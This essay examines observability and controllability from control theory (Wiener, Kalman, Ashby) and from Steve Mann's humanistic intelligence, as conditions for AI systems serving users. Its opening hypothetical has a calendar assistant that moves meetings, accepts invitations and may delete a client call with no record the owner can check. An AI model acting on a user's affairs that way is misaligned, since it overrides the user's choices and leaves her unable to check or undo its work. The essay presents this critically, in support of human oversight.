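# Observability and controllability of AI systems as conditions for serving human users

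## The question and the background it needs

Engineers look for observability and controllability in any system they intend to regulate. Roughly, a system is observable if its outputs reveal its internal state, and controllable if its inputs can steer it into the state the engineer wants. Control theory, the mathematics of regulating systems that change over time, defines both terms exactly. Designers of computers, and more recently of AI systems, have borrowed the terms to claim that a technology serves its users only if they can see and change what it is doing. Steve Mann, an engineer known for his wearable computers, made this claim most directly in his account of "humanistic intelligence", in which person and machine form a single feedback loop.

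Suppose a woman gives an AI assistant access to her calendar and asks it to sort out the clashes in a busy week. On Monday the calendar looks tidy. Two meetings have moved, an invitation she had left open is marked as accepted, and a call with a client is gone, though she can't tell whether the assistant or the client deleted it. She finds no list of changes. She could restore the old schedule by hand if she remembered it, but her colleagues already have the new times. The assistant may have done an excellent job, but she can't check its work or easily undo any mistakes.

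Windows Central's *Microsoft AI can now fix your meeting conflicts* described a feature of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, that moves a personal appointment or one-to-one meeting in the Outlook calendar when a more important meeting needs the slot. The calendar's owner was notified when a meeting moved and could set acceptable dates and times beforehand. This control was incomplete at launch, since someone who created a recurring meeting with the feature off could not turn it on for a single occurrence. Koskela (2026), in *How to get Copilot to stop automatically accepting your manager's meetings?*, described a cruder problem with the same assistant, but did not know whether anyone else had encountered it. One blog post does not show how common such problems are, but this is the kind of problem the claim is about.

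The claim combines three questions. The first is whether the two conditions are necessary, or whether the assistant could serve the woman well even if she could not see or change what it does. The second is whether they are sufficient. Even with a complete log and an undo button for every change, she may never open the log, or may read it and misjudge what it means for her week. The third is how much of each she needs. A record of every database entry is more than she can use, a one-line notice may be too little, and a request for approval before each change would hand the work back to her. Someone could answer "no" to the first two questions and still think the third matters most to a designer.

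### Feedback, and who is inside the loop

Most of the vocabulary comes from machines much simpler than an AI assistant. In *Cybernetics*, the 1948 book that named the study of control and communication in animals and machines, the mathematician Norbert Wiener used the example of a household thermostat. Somebody sets the dial to 20 degrees, and a thermometer measures the room's temperature. If the room is colder than the setting, the device opens the damper or increases the flow of fuel; if it is warmer, the device reduces the heat. The thermometer then measures the new temperature, and the device compares it with the setting again.

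In a home heating system, the dial setting and the weather are both inputs, although nobody chooses the weather. The thermometer reading is an output. The system's *state* is the set of internal facts that, together with future inputs, determine what it does next. These facts include the temperature of the walls and radiators and whether the burner is lit, as well as the temperature on the thermometer. Two houses can both read 19 degrees when only one has hot radiators and is about to warm up.

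A thermostat is a closed loop because it senses the effects of its last action and uses them to choose the next. A heater on a timer that runs from six to eight every morning, whatever the temperature, is an open loop. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) gave the example of an open loop in a music box, where a message passes from the mechanism to the dancing figures and stops there. His example of a closed loop was a lift. The operator should be able to open the outer door only if the lift is actually there, not merely because it should have arrived, since otherwise a passenger may step into an empty shaft. Wiener defined feedback as control based on actual rather than expected performance.

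Closing the loop does not guarantee good control. Radiators stay hot after the burner stops, so a thermostat that waits for 20 degrees before cutting the heat will overshoot. The delay between an action and the moment someone or something can perceive its effect is the *latency* of the loop, and Wiener showed how it does harm. In his scheme a motor turns a signal *Y* into an output *AY*. The loop multiplies that output by a factor λ, the strength of the feedback, and subtracts the result from the original command *X*:

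*Y* = *X* − λ*AY*, so that the output is *AY* = *X* · *A* / (1 + λ*A*).

When λ*A* is large, the output is close to *X*/λ and hardly depends on *A*. Feedback is useful for this reason, since a weak motor or a heavy load then makes little difference. But if *A* only delays the signal, the loop is stable only while λ is below 1. A disturbance of 4 units returns after each delay, multiplied by −λ each time. When λ is 0.5, the series runs 4, −2, 1, −0.5 and dies away, but when λ is 1.5, it runs 4, −6, 9, −13.5 and grows without limit. (These numbers illustrate the principle and don't describe a real boiler, because a household thermostat usually switches its heat fully on or off.) A person who reacts strongly to stale information runs a similar risk, because the situation has changed by the time they make each correction.

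Wiener pointed out that the thermostat's loop has no human being in it. The tenant belongs to a second loop around the first, in which she feels cold, looks at the dial and turns it up. If the display is covered and the dial is locked in the landlord's office, the inner loop still works, but the outer one is broken because the tenant can no longer read or adjust the thermostat. The calendar assistant also runs a closed loop when it reads the calendar, moves a meeting and checks for new clashes, and its owner may still be unable to see or control what it does.

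Calling an AI system "closed-loop" therefore does not establish whether its user can observe or control it. *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, a forum post on AI risk, argued for limits on closed-loop systems because an open-loop system needs someone else to improve it, which gives a human the chance to apply judgement. The post also conceded that no real system is fully open-loop, and that a language model can look open at one level but be closed at another, since its behaviour can change through memory and context while the underlying model stays the same. It matters more to a user whether a feedback loop includes her. Removing the thermometer from a thermostat would give the householder more work and a less comfortable house, without giving her any control she lacked before.

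### What "serve" means

To serve a user is to advance her aims in a way she would endorse if she knew what the assistant had done and what else it might have done. This informed judgement can differ from how she feels at the time. If an assistant cancels a difficult client call and tells her that her afternoon is free, she will be pleased until the client complains. Serving her may therefore mean telling her something unwelcome.

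Obedience also falls short when the assistant does what she said but not what she wanted. Suppose she tells it to keep Friday clear, and it cancels the hospital appointment for which she wanted Friday clear. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) collects stories of this kind. In one, by W. W. Jacobs, the owner of a monkey's paw that grants three wishes asks for £200. An official from the factory where his son works then arrives to report that the machinery has killed the son and that the company is sending £200 in consolation. In Wiener's industrial version, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum productivity, and its owner is bankrupted by a huge stock of unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

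An assistant that can look past its user's words and work out what she meant can also act on its own version of what she meant. Wiener saw this problem too. He observed that slave owners want their slaves to be both intelligent enough to help and wholly subservient, and that these qualities conflict; a clever Greek slave must often have directed his less intelligent Roman master. The phrase "as that person would endorse them" is meant to leave the final judgement with the user. Her judgement may still be hard to know in advance, and people change their minds about what they want once they see some of it.

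The definition deliberately leaves out the user's ability to observe and control the system. If serving someone already included that ability, the two conditions would be necessary by definition and there would be nothing to investigate. Wiener's warning was conditional. If we cannot interfere with a machine once we have started it, he wrote, we had better be quite sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire". On that view, the power to intervene protects a person against having stated her aim badly, and she needs less of it the more confident she can be that she stated the aim well.

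### Wiener, Licklider and Engelbart

Wiener also gave the reason for treating the two conditions as a pair. The signalman in *Cybernetics* works levers that set the signals and switches on a railway. He cannot assume that they have followed his orders, because a switch may have frozen or snow may have bent a signal arm. Each one therefore has a "telltale" in the signal tower that shows him its actual position. (The signalman is not wholly free, either. Interlocks prevent him from choosing some of the more disastrous combinations, so even in this early model good control did not mean unlimited control.)

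The medical counterpart is ataxia, a disorder of coordination. Wiener described a patient whose muscles are sound but whose damaged spinal cord no longer carries sensation from his legs. He can walk, though poorly, while he watches his feet, but he falls when blindfolded. A second patient still has that sensation, but an injury to the cerebellum leaves him unable to proportion his movements to it. When he tries to drink a glass of water, his arm swings so wildly that he spills it before it reaches his mouth. The first patient lacks information, while the second has both the information and the muscles he needs but still cannot act well. The second case suggests that a display and a set of buttons may not be enough for a user to control an AI system.

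By 1960 Wiener was applying this to machines that learn. Checkers programs of the time could beat the people who wrote them after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He argued that human action depends on feedback, so the power to change a machine's course doesn't help someone who lacks the information needed to use it. Speed makes this worse, because a machine may finish its task long before anyone understands how it did so, and criticism that arrives afterwards is useless.

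J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist, was more hopeful about the same mismatch. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), he imagined a commander trying to direct a battle with the computing service of the day. The commander formulates the problem today and spends tomorrow with a programmer. Next week the computer takes 5 minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to calculate, and the commander receives 20 feet of paper covered in numbers that suggest a tactic worth simulating. Although the computer is fast enough, getting this result takes the commander more than a week, and by then the battle is over.

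Licklider wanted to tighten that loop. People would set the goals, frame the hypotheses, choose the criteria and evaluate the results, while computers did the routine work in between. He recorded his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: searching, calculating and plotting graphs. He acknowledged that a sample of one was inadequate. His better argument concerns problems that nobody can state fully in advance. He granted that close interaction with the machine is unnecessary if a user can think a problem through beforehand. It becomes valuable when she cannot specify her aim at the start because she discovers it only by trying something and looking at the result.

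Douglas Engelbart of the Stanford Research Institute gave a more detailed picture in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), a report for the US Air Force on increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. His example, which he labelled as fiction, is an architect working at a screen about three feet across with a computer he calls his "clerk". The architect enters a reference line, and an excavation appears in the hillside. He specifies walls and a floor, checks them in the revised scene, and adjusts them until he is ready to move on. When he checks for glare, the clerk computes that one window will reflect strongly onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect could hardly have worked that out by eye, but he still decides what to do about the window.

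Engelbart treated a trained human being, together with his artifacts, language and methods, as a single system to be designed. Training affects observability because what a person can see in a system depends partly on what she has learned to read. An architect may therefore be able to read a screen that is opaque to his client.

Licklider, at least, openly contrasted this aim with automation. In many automated systems, he wrote, the people who remained were "there more to help than to be helped", doing the jobs that engineers had failed to automate. He conceded that machines alone would probably dominate thinking in the distant future, and argued for partnership only in the interim, which he put first at 15 years of use and then at anywhere from 10 to 500. An AI agent, a system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps with little instruction between them, is much closer to the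 machine that works alone than to Engelbart's clerk. Licklider's case for keeping people in the loop weakens as machines improve, because it rested largely on what they could not yet do. Wiener's case does not weaken in this way, because it rested on the speed of machines and the chance that we have given them the wrong purpose.

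## What observability and controllability mean in control theory

Wiener's signalman needs levers that work and an indicator that shows him the actual position of each switch. Around 1960, the engineer Rudolf Kalman formulated both needs precisely in mathematics. He asked what can be learned about a system from its outputs, and what states it can be driven to through its inputs. The resulting theory also gives a first answer to how much of a system a person must see and steer, which is usually less than all of it.

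### Kalman's definitions and tests

Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, began with Newtonian mechanics. Anyone who knows the present positions and momenta of a set of particles, and the forces that will act on them, can predict their motion without knowing how they came to be there. Here the positions and momenta are the state and the forces are the inputs. Kalman added that a state should hold no more information about the past than such a prediction needs. For a linear system whose rules stay the same over time, this gives two equations:

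d*x*/d*t* = *Fx* + *Gu*, and *y* = *Hx*.

Here *x* is the list of *n* numbers that make up the state, *u* is the list of inputs and *y* is the list of outputs. The matrix *F* describes how the state changes by itself, *G* how the inputs change it, and *H* which combinations of the state's numbers appear in the outputs. "Linear" means that doubling both the starting state and the inputs doubles all later states and outputs.

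The textbook chapter *Introduction and definition of controllability* defines a system as controllable if suitable inputs can take it from any state to any other. A system is observable if its inputs and outputs over some period determine its state. In *Lectures on Controllability and Observability*, Kalman (1968) called a state controllable if some input brings the system from that state to zero, and reachable if some input brings the system from zero to that state. The two properties coincide for the equations above, but they can differ when a system moves in discrete steps. For example, if a machine wipes its memory at every step and ignores all commands, every state is controllable in Kalman's narrower sense because it goes to zero, but no input can take the machine to any other state. Similarly, a user can turn off a device whose only control is an off switch, but can't direct it in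 any other way.

Kalman's tests reduce both questions to arithmetic. The system is controllable if and only if

rank [*G*, *FG*, *F*²*G*, …, *F*ⁿ⁻¹*G*] = *n*,

and observable if and only if

rank [*H*; *HF*; *HF*²; …; *HF*ⁿ⁻¹] = *n*,

where the semicolons mean that each block sits below the one before. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it contains. *G* holds the directions in which the inputs push the state at once, *FG* the directions in which the system's own motion then carries that push, and so on. If these directions fill all *n* dimensions, no part of the state is out of reach. In the same way, *H* represents what the outputs reveal immediately and *HF* what their rate of change adds. Both lists stop at the power *n* − 1 because higher powers of *F* add no new directions.

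If we swap the rows and columns of *F* and of *H*, the test for observability becomes the test for controllability of a different system. Every theorem about controlling linear systems therefore yields a theorem about observing them. This relationship is called duality. Kalman said in his lectures that no one had yet established duality as a theorem for nonlinear systems, though it had been a useful guide to research on them.

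### A car with one instrument

For a car on a straight road, the state is its position *p* and speed *v*, and the driver's input is the acceleration *u*, so d*p*/d*t* = *v* and d*v*/d*t* = *u*. In matrix form, *F* = [0 1; 0 0] and *G* = [0; 1].

Suppose the only instrument measures position. Then *H* = [1 0] and *HF* = [0 1], and the two rows together have rank 2. The car is observable, because successive positions reveal its speed. If the instrument is a speedometer instead, *H* = [0 1] and *HF* = [0 0]. The rank is 1, so the car is not observable. A passenger who watches the speedometer can work out how far the car has gone since she started watching, but not where it is. Two cars that start 10 kilometres apart and drive identically will always give identical readings, however accurate their speedometers are.

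The driver can reach any position and speed, since *G* = [0; 1] and *FG* = [1; 0] together have rank 2. She changes the speed directly, and the speed changes the position. To move the car 100 metres in 10 seconds, starting and ending at rest, she accelerates at 4 metres per second squared for 5 seconds and then brakes at the same rate for 5 seconds. By duality, measuring position corresponds to an input that acts directly on speed. The counterpart of the speedometer is an imaginary input that could move the car to any position along the road but could not change its speed.

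Both tests give only a yes or no, which leaves out much of what a driver would care about. A linear system that can reach a state at all can, in theory, reach it in as short a time as we like, but covering those same 100 metres in a hundredth of a second would take an acceleration of 4 million metres per second squared. Similarly, if each position reading may be wrong by a metre, two readings a second apart leave the average speed uncertain by up to 2 metres per second. Readings 100 seconds apart reduce this to 0.02, but the driver may need to know sooner. Being able to reach a state also doesn't mean being able to stay in it. The driver can pass the 100-metre post at 20 metres per second, but she can't remain at the post at that speed.

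### Seeing and steering only what will not settle

Engineers often don't need complete observability and controllability. If they only want the system to settle at a chosen state, they can ignore any parts of it that settle on their own.

The weaker conditions, detectability and stabilizability, concern a system's modes, which are patterns in its state that each grow or shrink at their own rate. A system is detectable if "all unstable states are observable" (Peet, *Lecture 09*). Stabilizability is the matching condition for inputs, and a system with uncontrollable modes meets it if those modes are stable (Oh, *Review of Linear System Theory*).

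Consider two quantities that change in steps. Left alone, *a* grows by a factor of 1.1 at each step and *b* shrinks by a factor of 0.5. The display shows only *a*, and the input *u* moves only *a*:

next *a* = 1.1*a* + *u*, next *b* = 0.5*b*, and *y* = *a*.

This system fails both of Kalman's tests, because each matrix has rank 1 where 2 is needed. If both quantities start at 100 and nobody intervenes, after ten steps *a* has reached 259 and *b* has fallen to 0.1. If the operator sets *u* = −0.6*a*, the growing quantity becomes 1.1*a* − 0.6*a* = 0.5*a*, so it halves at each step. Any multiplier between 0.1 and 2.1 would eventually bring it towards zero. Below 0.1 the correction is too weak to stop the growth, and above 2.1 each correction overshoots by more than the last. The operator never sees or touches *b*, but she doesn't need to because it shrinks without intervention.

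The system becomes dangerous if the display shows *b* but not *a*. The reading drops almost to zero within ten steps and stays there, while *a* grows to 117 times its starting value by step 50. No rule for responding to the display can help, because the display contains no information about *a*. If the display shows *a* but the input moves only *b*, the operator can see *a* growing but cannot affect it.

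In a linear system, feedback from the outputs can make the whole system settle if and only if every mode that doesn't settle by itself is both observable and controllable. The usual controller contains an observer, which is a running copy of the system's equations that receives the same inputs. The observer continually compares its predicted output with the real one and corrects its estimate of the state. The rest of the controller acts on that estimate. Engineers can design these two parts independently, which *Lecture 23* (Frazzoli, 2011) called the separation principle.

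"Settles by itself" is a weak requirement, though. A mode that shrinks by 1 per cent per step meets it, although it takes 69 steps to halve. The requirement also doesn't account for harm done before the mode settles. If a calendar assistant moved a meeting by mistake and the calendar always moved it back the next day, the error would count as harmless, even if the client had already turned up at the wrong time.

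### Estimating only what one needs

A system is functionally observable when its outputs are enough to determine a chosen combination of its state variables, *z* = *Lx*, even if they don't determine the whole state. *Functional observability and target state estimation in large-scale networks* (Montanari, Duan and colleagues, 2022) states that the outputs determine *z* if and only if adding the rows of *L* to the observability matrix leaves its rank unchanged. For example, a passenger who worries only about speeding needs to know the car's speed but not its position. With only a speedometer, *L* = [0 1] for speed passes the test and *L* = [1 0] for position fails.

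Montanari and colleagues used a network of ten variables, two of which have sensors, to show how a functional observer reduces the number of quantities to track. The observability matrix has rank 9, so nobody can reconstruct the full state, but a functional observer can still estimate the one variable of interest by tracking just two quantities. They then added a link that makes the whole network observable. A standard observer for this second network tracks all eight unmeasured variables, while the functional observer still needs only two. When they removed one of the sensors, the target remained recoverable, but the functional observer had to track seven quantities instead of two. They applied the method to power grids, where it helps to detect false measurements, and to epidemics, where it estimates infection rates in places with little testing.

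The symmetry between observability and controllability breaks down when only selected quantities matter. Suppose there are two separate water tanks and only their combined volume matters. A pump on one tank can bring the total to any level, as long as that tank has room and water, but a gauge on the same tank can't measure the total because it leaves out the other tank. Montanari and colleagues found that, in general, estimating a chosen quantity requires a stronger condition than the dual of the condition for controlling it.

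All of this assumes that the observer knows every input. *Strong Functional Observability and Strong Functional Detectability* (Darouach, 2026) addresses unmeasured faults and disturbances, which can cancel the state's effect on the instruments. In one example, all three state variables and the unknown input are active while every instrument reads zero. Strong functional observability requires the quantity of interest to be zero whenever the outputs stay at zero, whatever the unknown input does. Strong functional detectability requires only that the quantity decay to zero in that case. The hidden activity in the example does decay. By Darouach's criterion, an observer can recover the differences between the three variables immediately, but must wait for their common level to decay.

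### The cost of delay

Kalman's tests don't consider how old a reading is by the time somebody acts on it. Suppose an error *x* stays put when left alone, and a person corrects it at a rate *k* times the error she sees. If her information is *T* minutes old, then

d*x*/d*t* = −*k* · *x*(*t* − *T*).

The error dies away only if *kT* is less than π/2, about 1.57. At exactly that limit, it swings back and forth forever. We can check this with *x* = cos(*kt*), whose rate of change is −*k* sin(*kt*). A quarter of a cycle earlier, the error was sin(*kt*), so the equation holds when the delay is a quarter of a cycle, or *kT* = π/2. The error is then zero when she responds most strongly, because she is still correcting the peak she saw a quarter of a cycle ago. With a longer delay or a stronger response, the swings grow. They disappear only when *kT* is no more than about 0.37.

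In Wiener's delayed loop, the limit applied only to the strength of the feedback. Here corrections accumulate over time, so the limit applies to strength multiplied by delay. Someone who corrects at a rate of 0.5 per minute can tolerate information up to 3.1 minutes old. If her information is ten minutes old, she must keep her correction rate *k* below 0.157 per minute, which means responding gently and waiting.

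Waiting works only because this error stays constant. In the example with the growing quantity *a*, a correction proportional to a reading ten or more steps old will fail whatever its strength. The quantity grows too fast for any setting to be both strong enough to stop it and weak enough to avoid overshooting. A controller programmed with the equations can do better by calculating the present state from the old reading and its own past commands. A person would have to do that calculation in her head.

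### Variety, and whether a regulator needs a model

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics, derived a limit on regulation, the law of requisite variety, by counting, without equations of motion. Suppose a regulator faces eight possible disturbances and has two possible responses, A and B. The letters in the table are the outcomes.

| Disturbance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
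|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome under A | p | q | r | s | t | u | v | w |
| Outcome under B | t | u | v | w | p | q | r | s |

If the regulator chooses A for disturbances 1 to 4 and B for 5 to 8, only four outcomes (p, q, r and s) can occur. Four is the fewest possible, because no outcome appears twice in the same row, so with two rows each outcome can cover at most two of the eight disturbances. In general, *D* disturbances and *R* responses leave at least *D*/*R* outcomes, so holding the outcome to a single value here would take eight responses.

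Extra responses don't help a regulator that can't tell disturbances apart. If it can distinguish only two groups of disturbances, it must give the same response to everything within a group. One group contains at least four disturbances, and these lead to four different outcomes however many responses are available. What a person can achieve is therefore limited by how finely she can distinguish disturbances as well as by how many responses she has.

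The law assumes that, under any one response, different disturbances produce different outcomes. A house with thick walls violates this assumption because many kinds of weather produce nearly the same indoor temperature, so a heater with two settings may work very well. A designer can therefore either give people more responses or absorb disturbances before they matter. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to people and institutions, where variety includes how often someone can intervene and whether their decisions use the power they have. The extension is sensible, but this kind of variety is very hard to count, so the law no longer gives an exact bound.

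Ashby and Roger Conant made a more ambitious claim in 1970, in a paper whose title states that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Their proof supports a weaker claim, and it doesn't establish that a user must understand an AI assistant in order to steer it. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) points out that Conant and Ashby showed only that some good regulators are models, namely those that are not "unnecessarily complex". A thermostat with two identical burners could switch between them at random and regulate the room perfectly, but which burner it used would correspond to nothing in the room. Conant and Ashby also used a weak definition of a model, which required only a mapping from the states of the system to those of the regulator that preserves some of the system's structure.

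*The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) contrasts the claim with the internal model principle, a related but more rigorous result from control theory. Under certain assumptions, a controller that perfectly cancels a given class of disturbances must contain a copy of the dynamics that generate them. For example, to cancel a steady vibration completely, a controller needs a component that can oscillate at the same frequency. The principle concerns perfect cancellation, which is a stricter standard than most people require of a tool.

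Virgo and colleagues proved a replacement theorem that covers every good regulator, but they use "model" in a different sense. They begin with the situations an observer counts as good, such as a room between 19 and 25 degrees. A regulator is good if there is a set of good combined states that it and its environment never leave once they start in it. For each internal state of the regulator, the observer lists the environmental states paired with it in that set and treats the list as the regulator's belief. They showed that after each action and sensor reading, these lists change in a way that a careful reasoner's beliefs could, provided the reasoner may also forget things. An observer can therefore always interpret a good regulator as having a model.

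The interpretation may be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has one internal state and therefore one belief that never changes. The theorem covers the doorstop as well as a detective whose beliefs change with the evidence as he eliminates suspects. For this reason, Virgo and colleagues rejected Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should always begin by building a model. Experiments are still needed to determine whether a particular user needs a detailed mental model of a particular system.

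### What does not transfer to people

Kalman's tests need the matrices *F*, *G* and *H*, which nobody has for a system made up of a woman, her AI assistant and the colleagues whose meetings it moves. (Software engineers use "observability" more loosely, for how much they can learn from a program's logs and traces about what it is doing, and their usage involves no rank test.) Without the equations, she must learn about the assistant by giving it instructions and watching what happens. Kalman showed in 1963 that a linear system divides into four parts, according to whether each is controllable, observable, both or neither. He proved that experiments that start from rest and record only inputs and outputs can identify only the part that is both controllable and observable. In one of his examples, the current in an electrical circuit follows the voltage as if the circuit were a plain resistor,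 while the voltage also builds up a combination of magnetic flux and electric charge that never affects the current.

Linearity is a poor assumption for people too. Someone who receives twice as many warnings may respond to fewer of them. Kalman wrote in 1963 that nothing was known about the nonlinear versions of his problems. Mathematicians have since developed tests for nonlinear systems, but these often apply only near a given state and still require the system's equations.

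The definition also leaves out the effort of interpreting the outputs. A state counts as observable if the outputs determine it, even if nobody could do the calculation in time. Engineers face this difficulty too. Montanari and colleagues noted that a full observer for a large network takes a lot of resources to design and run, and they settled for an approximation of the smallest adequate set of sensors because finding the exact set is so hard computationally. A complete record of everything the assistant did to the calendar would make every change observable in Kalman's sense, but it would be of little use to an owner with five minutes before her next meeting.

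The most serious problem with treating stabilizability as enough is that it assumes a fixed goal. Chin and colleagues argued that engineering definitions of control are too rigid for social settings such as teaching and party politics. They defined control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, including the ability to set new goals later. Because this definition makes success part of control, it cannot show on its own whether control leads to success. But changing goals do alter what a person needs from a system. In the example of the two quantities, the operator could ignore *b* because she wanted it to be zero and it went there by itself. If she decides next week that *b* should be 10, she will have no way to move it there. A person who may change her goals must also be able to steer the quantities she might later care about.

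## Humanistic intelligence and other closed-loop models of people and machines

Steve Mann used "observability" and "controllability" without Kalman's equations, to describe what a person could reasonably expect of a wearable computer. In 2001 he called a machine controllable if its user could override it, but by 2016 he meant that the machine could sense its user. He used this later meaning when he argued that technology must be both observable and controllable to serve people.

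### The criteria of 1997

Mann summarised his idea in *Humanistic Intelligence (HI)*, a 1997 message to the online forum of Ars Electronica, an arts and technology festival in Linz. He wrote that artificial intelligence tries to produce machines with human-level intelligence, while humanistic intelligence joins a human and a machine so closely that the machine becomes an extension of the person's mind and body. Mann set three criteria for such a machine.

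The "ephemeral" criterion is mostly about latency. Mann wanted a wearable computer to respond as immediately as our own hands do. He also wanted its interface to stay the same for years, so that using it would eventually take almost no mental effort. He admitted that such an interface is not "user-friendly" in the usual sense, because the wearer may need years to learn it. The "eudaemonic" criterion requires the machine to fit its wearer physically and socially. It should be comfortable enough that she comes to treat it as part of herself, and other people should see it that way too, so a shop that asks customers to leave their bags at the counter should not expect her to leave her computer.

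The third criterion, the "existential" one, uses control theory's terms controllability and observability. The machine should give its user as much control as is reasonably practical ("existential controllability") and as much information about its operation and status as is reasonably practical ("existential observability"). Mann's example is an automatic camcorder with an electronic viewfinder and a well-designed manual override. The camera sets the exposure, but the user sees the result of each setting in the viewfinder and can change it. She remains in the feedback loop even though most of the decisions are automated, and she has more attention left for composing the shot.

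Mann therefore objected to "theft of control", which he defined as taking control away from a user who wants more of it, rather than to automation as such. A camera that sets exposure automatically, with no override, takes control from a photographer who wants a darker sky but not from someone who is happy with the automatic setting. This objection is milder than demanding that everyone control everything, but it depends on people knowing what they might want. The woman whose assistant deleted a client call, for example, will not ask for a way to restore it if she hasn't noticed that it is gone.

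The words "reasonably practical" weaken the criterion further, because Mann gave no test of what is practical. A manufacturer that leaves out an override can always cite cost or lack of space. Mann's own counter-example was a remote-controlled device, attached to prisoners, that causes them pain to make them obey. Any version of the criterion would rule out something so extreme, but it gives much less help to a designer deciding whether a camera needs three manual settings or ten.

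Mann's concern was political as well as technical. In *Humanistic Intelligence*, an essay for the same festival, he proposed "smart people" as an alternative to smart rooms, smart floors and smart toilets. He complained of department stores that film their customers but forbid customers to film. He also described a shop clerk who says that the computer won't allow a refund. The customer can't see the screen, so she doesn't know whether the clerk is following a rule or using one as an excuse. For a performance called *My Manager*, Mann wore a computer with a radio link to a remote "manager", so that he too could refer awkward questions to an authority that nobody else could reach.

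Some of Steve Mann's devices deliberately reduced what he could see and control. His wearable camera sent pictures over the internet to be copied in several countries, and he chose not to know how many copies existed or where they were, so that an assailant could not force him to destroy them. For the same reason, he encrypted private recordings with keys that only his friends and relatives held. Because he chose these arrangements in advance, they respect self-determination, the principle behind the existential criterion. They fit less easily with the demand for as much control as is practical, because giving up some control over his records made him less vulnerable to coercion.

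### Three modes and six signal paths

Mann had been building and wearing computers for more than 20 years when he described three modes in which wearable computers operate (*Wearable Computing*, 2001). In the first, constancy, the computer's inputs and outputs are always ready for use. A pocket calculator lacks constancy even if it is left switched on, because its owner must take it out to read the display or enter a number. A wristwatch is a borderline case because its wearer has to turn her wrist. A camera that is always running can save a scene that its wearer only later realises she wanted to record.

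In the second mode, augmentation, the wearer is busy with something else, such as walking down stairs, and the computer should help without distracting her. In the third, mediation, the computer filters what passes between the wearer and the world in either direction. It might replace a billboard she sees with something useful, or limit what others can learn about her. Mann defined privacy as the ability to regulate this outgoing information, so a wearer could let her family see more than strangers do.

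The model consists of the person, the computer and their surroundings. Signals can travel in both directions between any two of these, which gives six paths. Mann attached a desirable property to each path.

| Property | Path | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmonopolizing | Surroundings to person | The device does not cut her off from the world | A virtual reality game fails, because it replaces her view |
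| Unrestrictive | Person to surroundings | She can do other things while using it | She enters text while jogging |
| Observable | Computer to person | It can always get her attention if she wants it to | A viewfinder stays in view except when she blinks |
| Controllable | Person to computer | She can take control at any time | A "Halt" button stops a program that is opening 50 documents by mistake |
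| Attentive | Surroundings to computer | It senses what is going on around her | Radar in her clothing detects someone approaching from behind |
| Communicative | Computer to surroundings | She can use it to reach other people | It sends live video to friends when she is in danger |

The last two examples come from Mann's 1997 essay. His radar system also shows how he wanted a machine to present information. Small pads against his back vibrated on the left if somebody approached from the left, faintly at 20 or 30 metres and more strongly at 10. He had no display to read, and the signal always meant the same thing.

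In 2001 Mann turned this preference into advice. A device may use sophisticated processing, but its interface should not be so intelligent that it confuses the user, who should always be able to see how causes lead to effects. This advice is hard to apply to an assistant that learns its user's habits, because the assistant becomes a little harder to predict whenever learning changes how it handles a familiar request.

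His evidence was personal experience. He wrote that he might be the only person living continuously in a computer-mediated reality, except for at most a dozen or so of his students. Years of daily use can reveal problems that a one-hour laboratory session would miss. But the experience of an inventor who has spent decades adapting to his own device is poor evidence of how well it would work for other people.

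### From taking control to being sensed

In *Surveillance (oversight), Sousveillance (undersight), and Metaveillance (seeing sight itself)* (2016), Mann quoted a definition of humanistic intelligence that he credited to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and himself. By this definition, humanistic intelligence arises because there is "a human being in the feedback loop of a computational process", with the human and the computer "inextricably intertwined". His 2001 article had used nearly the same words without crediting the other two. The 2016 version adds a forecast that a wearable computer as intelligent as the human brain would combine with its wearer to form a superhuman "cyborg". His argument about serving people does not depend on this forecast.

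In ordinary use, surveillance is watching by someone in authority. Mann's word "sousveillance" means watching from below, as when a citizen films the police. The 2016 paper extends both words to machines. A machine practises surveillance when it senses people, whether through a camera, a microphone or data, and people practise sousveillance when they sense the machine. Humanistic intelligence needs both, because a feedback loop between a person and a machine needs signals in both directions. Mann called the machine's sensing of people "controllability (being watched)" and people's sensing of the machine "observability (watching)".

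Mann had in mind devices such as the surveillance cameras that manufacturers were selling concealed inside streetlights. When he opened a microwave motion sensor to see how it worked, he found that someone had ground the numbers off all the chips. Such devices gather information about people while revealing very little about themselves, and Mann concluded that surveillance alone "does not serve humanity".

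The two meanings of "controllable" are related, because in both papers the word labels the path from person to machine, and a machine has to sense a command before it can follow one. But a machine can also sense a person who has no control over it. For example, a camera in a car may detect that the driver is tired and report this to her insurer. Under the 2016 definition, this sensing makes the car controllable, although the driver has given no command and may not be able to turn the camera off. Under the 2001 definition, the car would be controllable only if she could override it.

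The argument that one-sided machines fail to serve people also assumes that only humanistic intelligence serves people, a premise Mann didn't defend. His definition implies only that a machine which senses people and reveals nothing is not humanistic intelligence. Some cases in the same paper are hard to reconcile with the assumption. Mann called beneficial sensing "bienveillance", and his examples include a toilet that flushes automatically and a light that comes on when someone enters. The user sees the flush or the light, so these machines aren't completely closed to her, but she learns nothing about the sensor and usually can't adjust it.

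The extended vocabulary makes the conclusion sound stronger than it is. Most people dislike surveillance because of who is watching and what the watcher might do to them. Once "surveillance" also covers a water tap that detects a hand, the fact that a machine senses people is not by itself a reason to object to it. We would also need to know who receives the information and what power they have.

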